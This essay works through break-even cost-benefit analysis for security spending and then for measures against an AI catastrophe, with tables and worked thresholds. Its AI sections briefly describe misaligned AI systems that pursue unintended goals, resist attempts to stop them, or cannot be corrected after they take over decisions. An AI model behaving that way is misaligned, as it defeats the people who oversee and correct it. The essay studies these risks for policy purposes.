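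A break-even test can be most misleading when most of the benefit comes from preventing an unlikely disaster. Suppose that detectors for smuggled nuclear bombs cost $100 million a year and would halve the risk of an explosion. Officials think there is a 10 percent chance that anyone is trying to smuggle a bomb. If someone is, the risk of an explosion that would do $1 trillion in damage is 1 in 200 a year. The detectors are very likely to be a waste of money, but their expected benefit is $250 million a year. Farber says it is a mistake to decide only by asking whether the benefit will probably exceed the break-even threshold.

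Sunstein can avoid that mistake because he allows officials to use expected values as well as single estimates. In this example, the expected value gives the right answer, provided officials include the 10 percent possibility. Farber suggests that they write out scenarios in which their assumptions fail, so that they are less likely to leave out the worst cases.

### Apples and oranges

Farber also objects to Sunstein's comparisons. Sunstein wrote that it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter's life as highly as a person's. Farber replies that the value of a statistical life reflects workers' pay for risky jobs, while the value of an otter comes from tourism, its place in the ecosystem and people's wish to protect it. He likens the comparison to "comparing the weight of an apple with the color of an orange". He expects an otter to be worth less than $9 million, but would not be surprised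 if a blue whale were worth more.

A different comparison can make the opposite conclusion seem obvious. Farber asks whether people would give up the price of one cigarette, about 25 cents, to keep a gallon of a nasty pollutant out of a lake. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, saying yes implies that stopping them is worth about $11 million a year, which is more than the value of a statistical life.

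This objection matters less for the analysis of security measures, because much of the loss from an attack consists of deaths, injuries and damage that agencies already know how to value. It matters more for privacy and reassurance. Farber would use a carefully designed survey to ask the public how much it values these, since he sees no reason to trust an official's intuition over a bus driver's. Sunstein distrusts such surveys because people give much the same answer whether the problem is large or small. Both concerns are reasonable, and neither surveys nor officials' intuition gives a figure precise enough to decide a close case.

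### The prison rape standards

Farber's most useful objection is that break-even analysis can turn a choice about how much to do into a choice between yes and no. His example is the Department of Justice's prison rape standards, which had to prevent only 1,671 rapes a year to break even. Several commenters on the proposal said that standards that passed so easily should be stricter.

The department refused, saying that some states might not fully carry out stricter standards because of the cost, might ignore them altogether, or might take money from other important work to pay for them. Farber found these reasons weak. If a state does not carry out a standard, it loses the benefit but also avoids the cost, so the comparison between the two need not change. He also saw no evidence that states would respond in the other ways.

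The easy pass doesn't prove that the commenters were right either. Stricter standards that cost twice as much would have broken even by preventing about 3,340 rapes a year, still only 1.3 percent of the total. But the original standards might have prevented most of those anyway. The department needed to ask whether the extra spending would prevent at least another 1,671 a year. It could have applied the break-even test to that question, but the question can't be answered from the threshold it published.

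Sunstein noticed the issue but set it aside, writing that the case would be especially interesting if stricter and looser versions had different costs and benefits. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* gives his answer in principle, which is that the executive orders in force at the time required agencies to show that benefits justified costs and to choose the approach with the highest net benefits. An agency that followed both requirements would not stop at the first version that broke even. But a single threshold can't show that an agency has chosen the best version, and Farber thinks it makes leaving that question out easier to defend.

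Farber would also give more weight to the law behind the standards. Congress had called for "zero tolerance" of prison rape and wanted preventing it to be a top priority, though it also wanted to limit the cost to prisons. He thinks the law should count in favour of protection when the numbers are unclear. This approach leaves the judgment to elected politicians, whereas a break-even threshold can make a political choice look like a calculation.

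Farber correctly notes that Sunstein offers no experiments or follow-up studies to show that break-even analysis improves decisions, but Farber offers none for his alternatives either. In *Unquantified Benefits* (Farber 2022), he later cautioned that more complicated analysis takes staff time and delays rules, which does harm if the rules are good. That caution applies to his alternatives too.

### Stating a best guess

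Many agencies do not calculate a break-even threshold. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that 36.7 percent of the 30 major rules the White House reviewed in fiscal year 2023, excluding those that mainly transfer federal money, did not quantify either costs or benefits. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, think such gaps may lead to both too much regulation and too little. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), they propose that agencies state a best guess for the missing number and revise it as they learn more.

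Masur and Posner's proposal would require an agency to estimate how many attacks it expects a measure to avert, which break-even analysis lets it avoid. TSA said that to break even, its scanners had to avert one attack every five to seven years on typical aircraft. If TSA had guessed that they would avert one every ten years, they would have failed on its own figures, unless it added the wider economic losses it had left out. A guess of one every four years would have supported the scanners, but critics could have asked what it was based on.

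A best guess also lets an agency calculate the net benefit of several versions of a measure and choose between them. To include rare disasters, the guess has to be an average over all the possibilities, since in the nuclear example the most likely number of smuggled bombs is zero. The main disadvantage is that readers may mistake a weak guess for a measurement. An agency can reduce this risk by publishing the guess and the threshold together, so readers can see how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. Evidence about attack rates also arrives slowly, so a poor guess could go uncorrected for decades, although tests of checkpoints could correct a guess about effectiveness much sooner.

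### When the last dollars are wasted

A programme as a whole can repay its cost even though part of the spending is wasted. Suppose the railway from the earlier examples would face one successful bombing every four years without any checks. Each bombing costs $2 billion, so the expected loss is $500 million a year. The railway can check bags at some or all of its stations, or use sniffer dogs instead.

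| Programme | Cost per year | Risk removed | Net benefit per year | Attack rate at which the programme breaks even | Attack rate at which the extra spending breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag checks at the largest stations | $20 million | 12% | $40 million | 1 every 12 years | 1 every 12 years |
| Bag checks at half the main stations | $50 million | 20% | $50 million | 1 every 8 years | 1 every 5.3 years |
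| Bag checks at all main stations | $100 million | 25% | $25 million | 1 every 5 years | 1 every 2 years |
| Bag checks at every station | $150 million | 28% | −$10 million | 1 every 3.7 years | 1 every 1.2 years |
| Sniffer dogs instead | $40 million | 24% | $80 million | 1 every 12 years | – |

Checking bags at all the main stations passes the test, because it costs $100 million and saves $125 million. But checking bags at only half of them would cost $50 million and save $100 million. Adding the other half costs another $50 million and saves only $25 million more, so the railway would do better to leave those stations out. Buying the dogs would be better still, because they remove almost as much risk for less than half the cost of checking all the main stations.

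The last column applies the break-even test to each increase in spending. Extending the checks from half the main stations to all of them is worthwhile only if bombers would otherwise succeed at least once every two years, which is twice the assumed rate. This calculation requires an estimate of how much risk each version of the measure removes, which few agencies have. But even a rough estimate might show that checking the remaining stations removes very little additional risk.

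Choosing the programme with the lowest threshold doesn't work either, because it favours small programmes that do only the easiest work. Checks at only the largest stations break even at a lower attack rate than checks at half the stations, but they bring a smaller net benefit. The dogs have the same threshold as the smallest programme and twice its net benefit.

### The 37 percent rule

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a firm should spend in total to protect a set of information. The firm's expected loss is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage. Spending more reduces the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that the firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. For two broad families of curves relating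 spending to the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb found that the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss without the additional spending.

The simplest case shows where this number comes from. Suppose that spending z leaves a share e^(−kz) of the original risk, where a larger k means more effective security. The firm wants to minimise the remaining loss plus the spending:

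E × e^(−kz) + z

The last dollar saves one dollar when kE × e^(−kz) = 1. Solving for z and dividing by E gives the best spending as a share of the expected loss:

z*/E = ln(kE) / (kE)

This share is largest, at 1/e, when kE equals e (about 2.72). If security is much more effective than that, the firm needs little of it, and if it is much less effective, little of it is worth buying. When kE is below 1, the firm should spend nothing. For the same reason, Gordon and Loeb say that a firm should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) points out that information that is already well protected may not justify further spending either.

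A firm with an expected loss of $10 million and kE equal to e should spend about $3.7 million. This removes 63 percent of the risk and leaves a net benefit of $2.6 million. If it spends $6 million, it removes 80 percent of the risk, but the net benefit falls to $2 million. It would pass a break-even test at any budget up to about $9.2 million, which is two and a half times the best amount.

The $75 billion increase in counterterrorism spending would satisfy the rule only if the expected loss before the increase were at least $204 billion a year, or about one September 11 every year. To break even, the increase would need an expected loss of $75 billion a year if it removed all the remaining risk, and more if it removed only part of it.

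### Where the rule fails

The 37 percent figure is still popular. Active Cyber (2026), a trade blog, described it as a benchmark for rational planning. But the figure depends on the shape of the curve, and researchers soon challenged it. Shostack + Friends' *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) pointed to one such challenge, a paper by Jan Willemson.

As a counterexample, suppose that every $1 million spent removes one-ninth of the original risk, until none is left at $9 million. If the expected loss is $10 million, each $1 million saves about $1.1 million, so the firm should spend the full $9 million, or 90 percent of its expected loss. The answer would not change much if the returns diminished very slightly. Something similar happens when protection can't be bought in parts. An airline gets no protection from half a cockpit door, so it has to compare the full price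 of the door with the full benefit.

Yuliy Baryshnikov's 2012 proof of the rule depends on certain conditions, although *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that he proved it in full generality. According to *SECAdvisor* (2023), the curve has to be log-convex, which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The counterexample breaks this condition because its eighth million removes half of the remaining risk and its ninth removes all of it. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) adds that the rule assumes the firm has found the best set of measures at every budget, which is a large part of the problem the firm is trying to solve.

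The original model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) instead models an attacker who decides how much effort to invest. In that model, a defender may do best by spending up to the whole loss from a successful breach, and Gordon and Loeb's model gives too low a budget across a wide range of cases. Since terrorists also respond to security, 37 percent is a poor limit for counterterrorism budgets. The best budget is still usually well below the largest one that breaks even, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

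### Other ways to decide

Officials can compare measures by their cost per unit of risk reduction. Cockpit barriers clearly beat air marshals on this comparison. It doesn't require estimates of the attack rate or the loss, so it is useful when a government has a fixed budget for one kind of attack. If the loss is the same for every measure, it gives the same ranking as break-even thresholds, because λ* is C/r divided by L, and so it shares their bias towards small programmes. Officials can't use it to tell whether even the top-ranked measure is worth buying, or to compare a measure against hijackings with one against bombs on trains unless they put both losses on a common scale.

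Robust rules are meant to identify a choice that does acceptably well across a range of possibilities. Farber describes one that takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Suppose the railway can't say whether bombers would succeed once every two years or once every 20. Its $100 million of bag checks would have a net benefit of $150 million at the higher rate and a net cost of $75 million at the lower one. The checks are worthwhile if the railway gives the higher rate more than one-third of the weight. Under a pure worst-case rule, the higher rate gets all the weight, so the railway always adopts the checks. Farber likes the weighted version because it takes extreme cases into account and shows how officials decided when the range includes the break-even point. But someone still has to choose the weight, and he acknowledges that interest groups may exaggerate the scenarios, which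 a group that wants more security could do simply by imagining a worse attack.

A safe minimum standard rules out choices that officials consider too dangerous, however much money they save. A related rule sets a maximum probability for a particular disaster, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a nuclear explosion in a city, and officials look for the cheapest way to stay below it. This approach suits dangers with a point of no return whose location is unknown, such as the collapse of a fishery. Some economists treat the standard as absolute when it protects something people can't live without, while others treat it only as a reason to examine costs and benefits more closely. The standard still requires bounds. Research that Farber cites found that it is the best policy if managers can put lower limits on how serious the catastrophe would be and on how the risk changes as they approach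 it. Officials would also struggle to show they had met the standard, because by the rule of three it would take about 3,000 years without an explosion to be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000.

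## How much must a measure cut the risk of an AI catastrophe to justify its cost?

Some economists and philosophers argue that governments should spend far more to prevent AI systems from causing a global catastrophe. The loss would be so large that even a tiny cut in its probability could justify a large cost. It is harder to judge whether spending would achieve that cut for AI than for terrorism.

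The catastrophe in question would kill most or all people, or leave humanity permanently unable to control its own future. People could cause it by misusing AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines someone using a data centre full of expert-level AI systems to invent a virus far deadlier than smallpox. Misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers never intended, could also cause it if they were more capable than people and resisted attempts to stop them.

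Neither of these things has happened, so there are no past cases to count. The years without a catastrophe are also less informative than the years without a hijacking, because airliners have been within reach of hijackers for decades, whereas AI systems that could cause a global catastrophe are very new, if they exist at all. And if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

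### The threshold for American lives

An attack rate makes no sense for an event that can happen only once. The analyst instead uses the probability p that the catastrophe will happen within some period, such as ten years. A measure that lowers this probability by Δp is worth Δp × L. Setting this equal to the measure's total cost C gives the break-even threshold:

Δp* = C / L

Counting only American lives, L is about 340 million people multiplied by a VSL of $10 million, or $3.4 quadrillion.

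| Total cost | Cost per American | Cut in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3 | 1 in 3.4 million |
| $10 billion | $29 | 1 in 340,000 |
| $100 billion | $294 | 1 in 34,000 |
| $1 trillion | $2,940 | 1 in 3,400 |

The US Department of Transportation now uses a higher VSL, $14.2 million, which would lower the $100 billion threshold to 1 in 48,000. Counting people in other countries would lower it much further. If the catastrophe killed only half of Americans, the threshold would double. If people survived but permanently lost control of their future, the VSL could not be used to estimate the loss.

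### Small risks, large risks and delay

The VSL holds only for small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying might well pay close to $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk. At the same rate, removing a 1 in 100 risk would cost $100,000, which is more than most people earn in a year, and avoiding certain death would cost $10 million, which few people have. Dollars are harder to give up as a person gets poorer, so the amount people will pay grows more slowly than the risk.

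Americans would therefore not pay $3.4 quadrillion, about 118 times what the country produces in a year, to avoid certain extinction. But a $100 billion programme that breaks even costs each American $294 and cuts their risk of death by 1 in 34,000, which is the kind of trade the VSL describes. Surveys often use cuts of around 1 in 10,000, for which the country would pay $340 billion. For much larger cuts, the formula exaggerates the benefit and makes the threshold too low.

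The VSL may also err in the other direction and undervalue protection against a risk that everyone shares, because it comes from separate risks to individuals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) notes that people may accept a risk to themselves more readily than the same risk to humanity, because their children can outlive them if the risk is theirs alone.

If the money is spent now and the catastrophe would come n years later, discounting at a rate i raises the threshold:

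Δp* = C × (1 + i)^n / L

Without discounting, a $100 billion measure breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 34,000. If the catastrophe is ten years away, that threshold rises to 1 in 25,000 at a discount rate of 3 percent and 1 in 17,000 at 7 percent. If it is 50 years away, the threshold at 7 percent is about 1 in 1,150. Discounting matters less for AI than for slower dangers, because most work on AI risk concerns the next decade or two.

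Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the risk of extinction is part of the discount rate, because people care less about a future they may not live to see. A higher risk of extinction therefore weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it. The effect is modest over ten years. If other dangers had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, preventing an AI catastrophe at the end of the decade would be worth about a tenth less.

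### A $400 billion package

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, makes the most conventional cost-benefit case. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent and constant, their combined risk is about 1.85 percent per decade. An American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within ten years is then about 1 percent, or ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

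Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against all three dangers and expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, partly through a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion.

They assume the package would cut the combined risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. This figure is their own judgment, not the result of a model or experiment. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that differ only in what we are uncertain about, and claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

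If the package cut the risk by 0.1 points, it would save an expected 181,500 American lives. Shulman and Thornley value these at $7 million each, the bottom of the government's range at the time, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. Even if only Americans already alive are counted, the discounted benefit is about $517 billion.

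On these assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the combined risk by about 0.06 percentage points (1 in 1,600), which is about 3 percent of that risk. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs, assuming an $11.8 million value of a statistical life and a 3 percent discount rate.

This doesn't show that the AI spending is worthwhile, because the other measures could provide all the benefit. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be justified just by making pandemics like Covid-19 less likely. On their cautious values, the $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. If Ord is right about AI, that is only about 0.15 percent of the risk over the decade. The case for the AI spending depends on whether it can achieve that reduction, and the 0.1-point assumption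 doesn't help in judging this because it covers the whole package.

### Jones's share of GDP

Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts by comparing the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. Jones admits the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and few people think 4 percent was exactly the right amount.

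The main argument uses a model of a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The danger comes once, after ten years. If the person spends x on reducing the risk, the remaining risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 percent and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The person keeps spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Each dollar of consumption given up matters more as spending rises, so the model does not use the same VSL for large payments.

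Jones calculated that the best budget in the baseline case is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values, including starting risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

Spending is not worthwhile at all if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones expresses this condition as:

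ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case, W is 0.6 and the product ξTW is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget is also zero if the starting risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

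However, these results seem to contain a mistake. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk. But Jones estimates that people would pay only 0.6 years of GDP to eliminate all of it. A budget that costs more than twice what complete success would be worth can't be the best one. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but treats ten years of spending as if it were a single year's sacrifice.

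Correcting this removes T from the condition. The product in the baseline case falls to 0.3, or about 0.4 without Jones's rounding, so the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety and the best budget is zero. Most of the 10 million runs would also give zero. But if the starting risk is 5 percent and the other baseline values stay the same, the corrected model gives a best budget of about 8 percent of GDP a year. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

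In the published version, a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones again concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP to reduce the risk is justified in most cases. The model doesn't support that conclusion for risks of 0 to 2 percent. It could support it for the higher risks that many AI researchers report, if spending is as effective as Jones assumes.

### The price of removing all the risk

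Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate what share of their consumption people would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk. They consider a future in which AI takes over the main decisions in society and makes the economy grow by 5 to 40 percent a year. In their low-risk case, there is a 1 percent chance that this AI is misaligned and kills everyone immediately. There is also a 1 percent chance that an AI that starts with good goals can't be corrected later and causes extinction after 50 years.

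People would give up at least 10 percent of their consumption to avoid even these risks. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, they would give up 25 percent. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, they would give up 87.5 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

These figures are the most that complete safety would be worth. They don't include an estimate of how much risk a given amount of spending removes, so we can't conclude from them that spending 10 percent of consumption would be worthwhile. The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds. If consumption grows by 30 percent a year, people who permanently give up a quarter of it stay only about a year behind where they would have been. Losing a quarter of today's consumption would be a much greater hardship.

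### Counting future generations

An existential catastrophe would also prevent future people from being born. Jones considers the effect of counting just one future generation, as large as the present population. Its members would have their whole lives ahead of them, so Jones values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. Including this generation triples L and lowers the $100 billion threshold from 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 102,000. In Jones's uncorrected model, it raises the best budget from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

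The break-even risk reduction is much smaller if many more people could live in the future. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion people could, and that each life counts as $10 million today. A measure that costs $100 billion would then break even if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100 million. Spending everything the United States produces in a year would break even if it cut the risk by 1 in 345,000.

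Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their analysis because they think counting them would commit governments to imposing extreme costs on people alive today for minuscule cuts in risk. Voters would not support such a policy. The argument for counting future generations also depends on the view that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future people never existed, which many people reject. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the most effective measures.

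They would still count what citizens are willing to pay to benefit future generations. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. People alive today would thus decide how much weight to give future people.

The threshold depends on how future lives are discounted, and a break-even test is useful only between two extremes. At 3 percent a year, a life valued at $10 million 500 years from now is worth less than $4 today, so distant generations hardly change the threshold. Growiec and Prettner point out that with no discounting and a future that never ends, the value of avoiding extinction is infinite. The threshold is then zero, and any measure that reduces the risk at all is justified, whatever it costs.

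### Does it matter that nobody agrees on the risk?

People can calculate the threshold, Δp*, without agreeing on p, but a measure can't remove more risk than there is. Dividing Δp* by p gives the share of the risk that the measure must remove to justify its cost. The 5 percent figure in the table comes from the surveys of AI researchers. Growiec and Prettner collected the other estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, a campaign group.

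| Estimate of the risk | Share to remove for $1 billion | For $100 billion | For $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (upper limit of Yann LeCun's estimate) | 0.3% | 29% | More than all of it |
| 0.38% ("superforecasters", people with good forecasting records) | 0.008% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 5% (median AI researcher) | 0.0006% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) | 0.00006% | 0.006% | 0.06% |

LeCun and Hinton are both pioneers of modern AI, but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of at least 5,000. The estimates also cover different periods and outcomes. Even so, someone who accepts LeCun's upper limit could support a $1 billion programme that removes 1/340 of the risk. The disagreement matters much more for very large programmes.

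Growiec and Prettner break the probability of an AI catastrophe into steps, which helps explain why estimates differ so much. For a catastrophe to happen, powerful enough AI has to arrive, take over important decisions, and either be misaligned from the start or go wrong later without accepting correction. Giving each of these four possibilities a 50 percent chance produces a 19 percent risk of catastrophe, while lowering the last three to 1 percent each produces a risk of about 0.01 percent. There are no past cases to check either set of numbers against.

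*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned AI would harm people, without examining whether it would have reasons to help or harm them. If such an AI would often have reason to keep people alive, p is lower than these studies assume. Measures would then have to remove a larger share of the risk to meet the same thresholds.

### What does a billion dollars buy?

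The studies differ just as much about how effective spending is. In Jones's baseline case, the first $1 billion would cut the risk by about 1 in 8.3 million, less than the 1 in 3.4 million needed to break even. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that each $1 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 400,000, which is about 20 times as much, though their figure covers three dangers. Their preferred estimate is 100 times Jones's. Neither study's figures for effectiveness come from measurement.

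Jones's baseline may be too pessimistic about small budgets. In it, eliminating half of the removable risk would take a year's GDP, and the first billion dollars would reduce risk hardly more than the hundredth billion. But the first researchers in a neglected field may find the easiest improvements.

A simpler calculation in the same paper allows for this. Jones supposes that spending 1 percent more always reduces the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. With a 1 percent risk, the best total budget is 0.01 × 1 percent × $10 million, or $1,000 per person. Jones treats this as a yearly amount, but spread over ten years it is $100 per person a year, or $34 billion a year for the United States. With the same starting risk and VSL, the best budget is either nothing or $34 billion a year, depending on how much the early spending achieves.

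Years without a catastrophe won't show whether a measure cuts the risk enough to justify its cost, since a cut of 1 in 34,000 would hardly change how often catastrophes occur. Evidence about how much a particular measure can cut the risk would help more than another estimate of the total risk.

### What if safety delays the benefits of AI?

Research on making AI safer costs little more than the salaries and computing power it uses. A rule that delays AI can also deprive people of the wealth and medical treatments that AI would have brought, and the analyst has to add those losses to C. If a one-year delay cost the United States 1 percent of a year's GDP, or about $290 billion, it would have to cut the risk by 1 in 12,000 to break even. If 300,000 Americans whom AI would have saved also died because of the delay, the cost would be about $3.3 trillion and the threshold about 1 in 1,000.

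Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent might believe that a year's delay would remove a hundredth of it, which is enough to justify the cost. For someone who accepts LeCun's estimate, the delay would not be worth its cost even if it removed the whole risk. A delay might also reduce the risk less than its supporters hope. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth could be safer because it might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner.

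In a 2025 paper, Jones avoids this trade-off by assuming that AI will be developed anyway. Growiec and Prettner address it by calculating the highest risk of immediate extinction that people should accept in return for faster growth. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, that risk is 0.28 percent if wellbeing levels off towards a ceiling as consumption rises, and 45 percent if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Growiec and Prettner think the ceiling is more realistic. But the difference is so large that the case for delaying AI depends heavily on how much people would gain from becoming extremely rich, which we can hardly infer from today's spending habits.

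### Present spending

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. The largest funder alone committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated November 1, lists 13 funders whose giving totals about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some grants twice, but exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety work and most government spending.

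Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, about $500 for every $1 that funders gave to AI safety that year. This ratio suggests that AI safety is neglected, but it doesn't show that more safety spending would be worthwhile.

Counting only American lives, the present spending of $1.85 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by 1 in 1.8 million. Spending 1 percent of American GDP, about $290 billion a year, would be more than 150 times as much, and would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 12,000 each year. Even if the present spending easily meets its threshold, the larger budget might not, because there may not be enough good projects or people to use the money well. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is already the main limit on how much it can do.

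## Can the test tell good AI risk measures from bad ones?

If we count only American lives, an AI catastrophe would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, so a $1 million project breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 3.4 billion. A well-designed safety experiment probably reduces it by at least that much. A dull conference arguably does too, because two attendees might have a useful conversation. If both pass, the test doesn't help a funder choose between them.

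A low threshold is useful when there is evidence that a measure does far more than the minimum. The prison rape standards had to prevent fewer than one prison rape in 100 to break even, and a cockpit barrier physically obstructs every hijacker. Most AI risk measures have no comparable evidence. If one person claims that a project cuts the risk by one in a million and another says that it does nothing, neither can show that the other is wrong.

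Even an experiment on billions of worlds could fail to show whether a measure reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose researchers could run the many worlds that Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine, each with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and give half of them a measure that cuts the risk by one in a million, to 0.9999 percent. They would need about 150 billion worlds in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

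### Tiny chances of huge losses

Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. You are almost certain he is lying, but he can keep raising the reward until its size multiplied by the tiny chance of getting it exceeds what is in your wallet. Anyone who always maximises expected value then has to hand over the wallet. Most people find that absurd, but they disagree about which step in the reasoning to reject.

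A fixed loss limits what the mugger can ask for. If L is $3.4 quadrillion, a stranger who wants $1,000 to prevent an AI catastrophe must persuade you that he has at least a 1 in 3.4 trillion chance of succeeding. If L includes every future generation, a much smaller chance is enough. Shulman and Thornley's complaint that the argument from future generations "overshoots" is partly about this. Leaving those generations out reduces the problem, but the stranger can still very easily claim a 1 in 3.4 trillion chance.

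If we ignored any probability below a cutoff, such as one in a million, as some philosophers would, the answer would depend on how people divide up the work. A thousand projects that each cut the risk by 1 in 3 million would together cut it by about 1 in 3,000, which is worth more than $1 trillion, but a cutoff applied to each project would reject all of them. A driver who used the cutoff would also see no reason to wear a seat belt on a short trip.

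A better response is to accept small probabilities in a break-even test if evidence supports them. The chance that a seat belt will save the driver's life on one trip is tiny, but crash records show roughly how large it is. No comparable evidence supports the mugger's 1 in 3.4 trillion, and the chance that paying him makes things worse could be just as large. For AI measures, a limit on how much a measure could achieve provides part of the evidence needed.

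### The most a measure could be worth

A measure can't remove more risk than exists, and most measures address only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Its value therefore has an upper limit:

value ≤ p × s × e × L

Here p is the total risk of catastrophe, s is the share of that risk that the measure addresses, and e is the largest fraction of that share it could plausibly remove. Suppose a measure addresses 10 percent of the risk and could remove at most 20 percent of that share. It could then remove at most 2 percent of the total risk.

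| Total risk (p) | Most the measure could be worth |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $68 million |
| 0.01% | $6.8 billion |
| 0.38% | $260 billion |
| 1% | $680 billion |

If this measure costs $1 billion, it can break even only if p, the total risk, is at least about 1 in 68,000. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a million should reject it, even if it works as well as it can. Without the 2 percent limit on how much of the risk the measure can remove, that person might have accepted it because it only had to cut the risk by 1 in 3.4 million. That cut would be nearly 30 percent of their estimate of the total risk.

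The limit can rule a measure out, but it can't show that one is worthwhile, because the true effect may be anywhere below the limit. It also rules out few small projects. A $1 million project with the same s and e breaks even at a total risk of 1 in 68 million, and hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the risk is that low.

Narrower estimates of s and e make the limit more useful. At a total risk of 1 percent, a measure that addresses a thousandth of the risk and could remove 5 percent of that is worth at most $1.7 billion, so a government could reject it at $10 billion without knowing anything more about it. The p in the formula should be the risk that remains after other safeguards. A new cockpit barrier, for example, can stop only the hijackers who get past all the other security measures.

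People who are unsure about p should use their average estimate. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance that p is 1 percent, and a 90 percent chance that it is one in a million, has an average of about 0.1 percent. The limit is then $68 billion, but that figure is only as reliable as the 10 percent estimate.

### Measures that backfire

The upper limit assumes that a measure can only help. Suppose instead that it has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or a fifth, of what it would be if the measure were certain to help, so the potential cut must be five times as large for the measure to break even.

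For a cheap measure, the chance of harm matters much more than the cost. A $100 million programme might change the risk by 1 in 100,000 in either direction, a change worth $34 billion. A guess that it has a 51 percent chance of helping gives an expected benefit of $680 million, far more than it costs, but a guess of 49 percent gives an expected harm of the same size.

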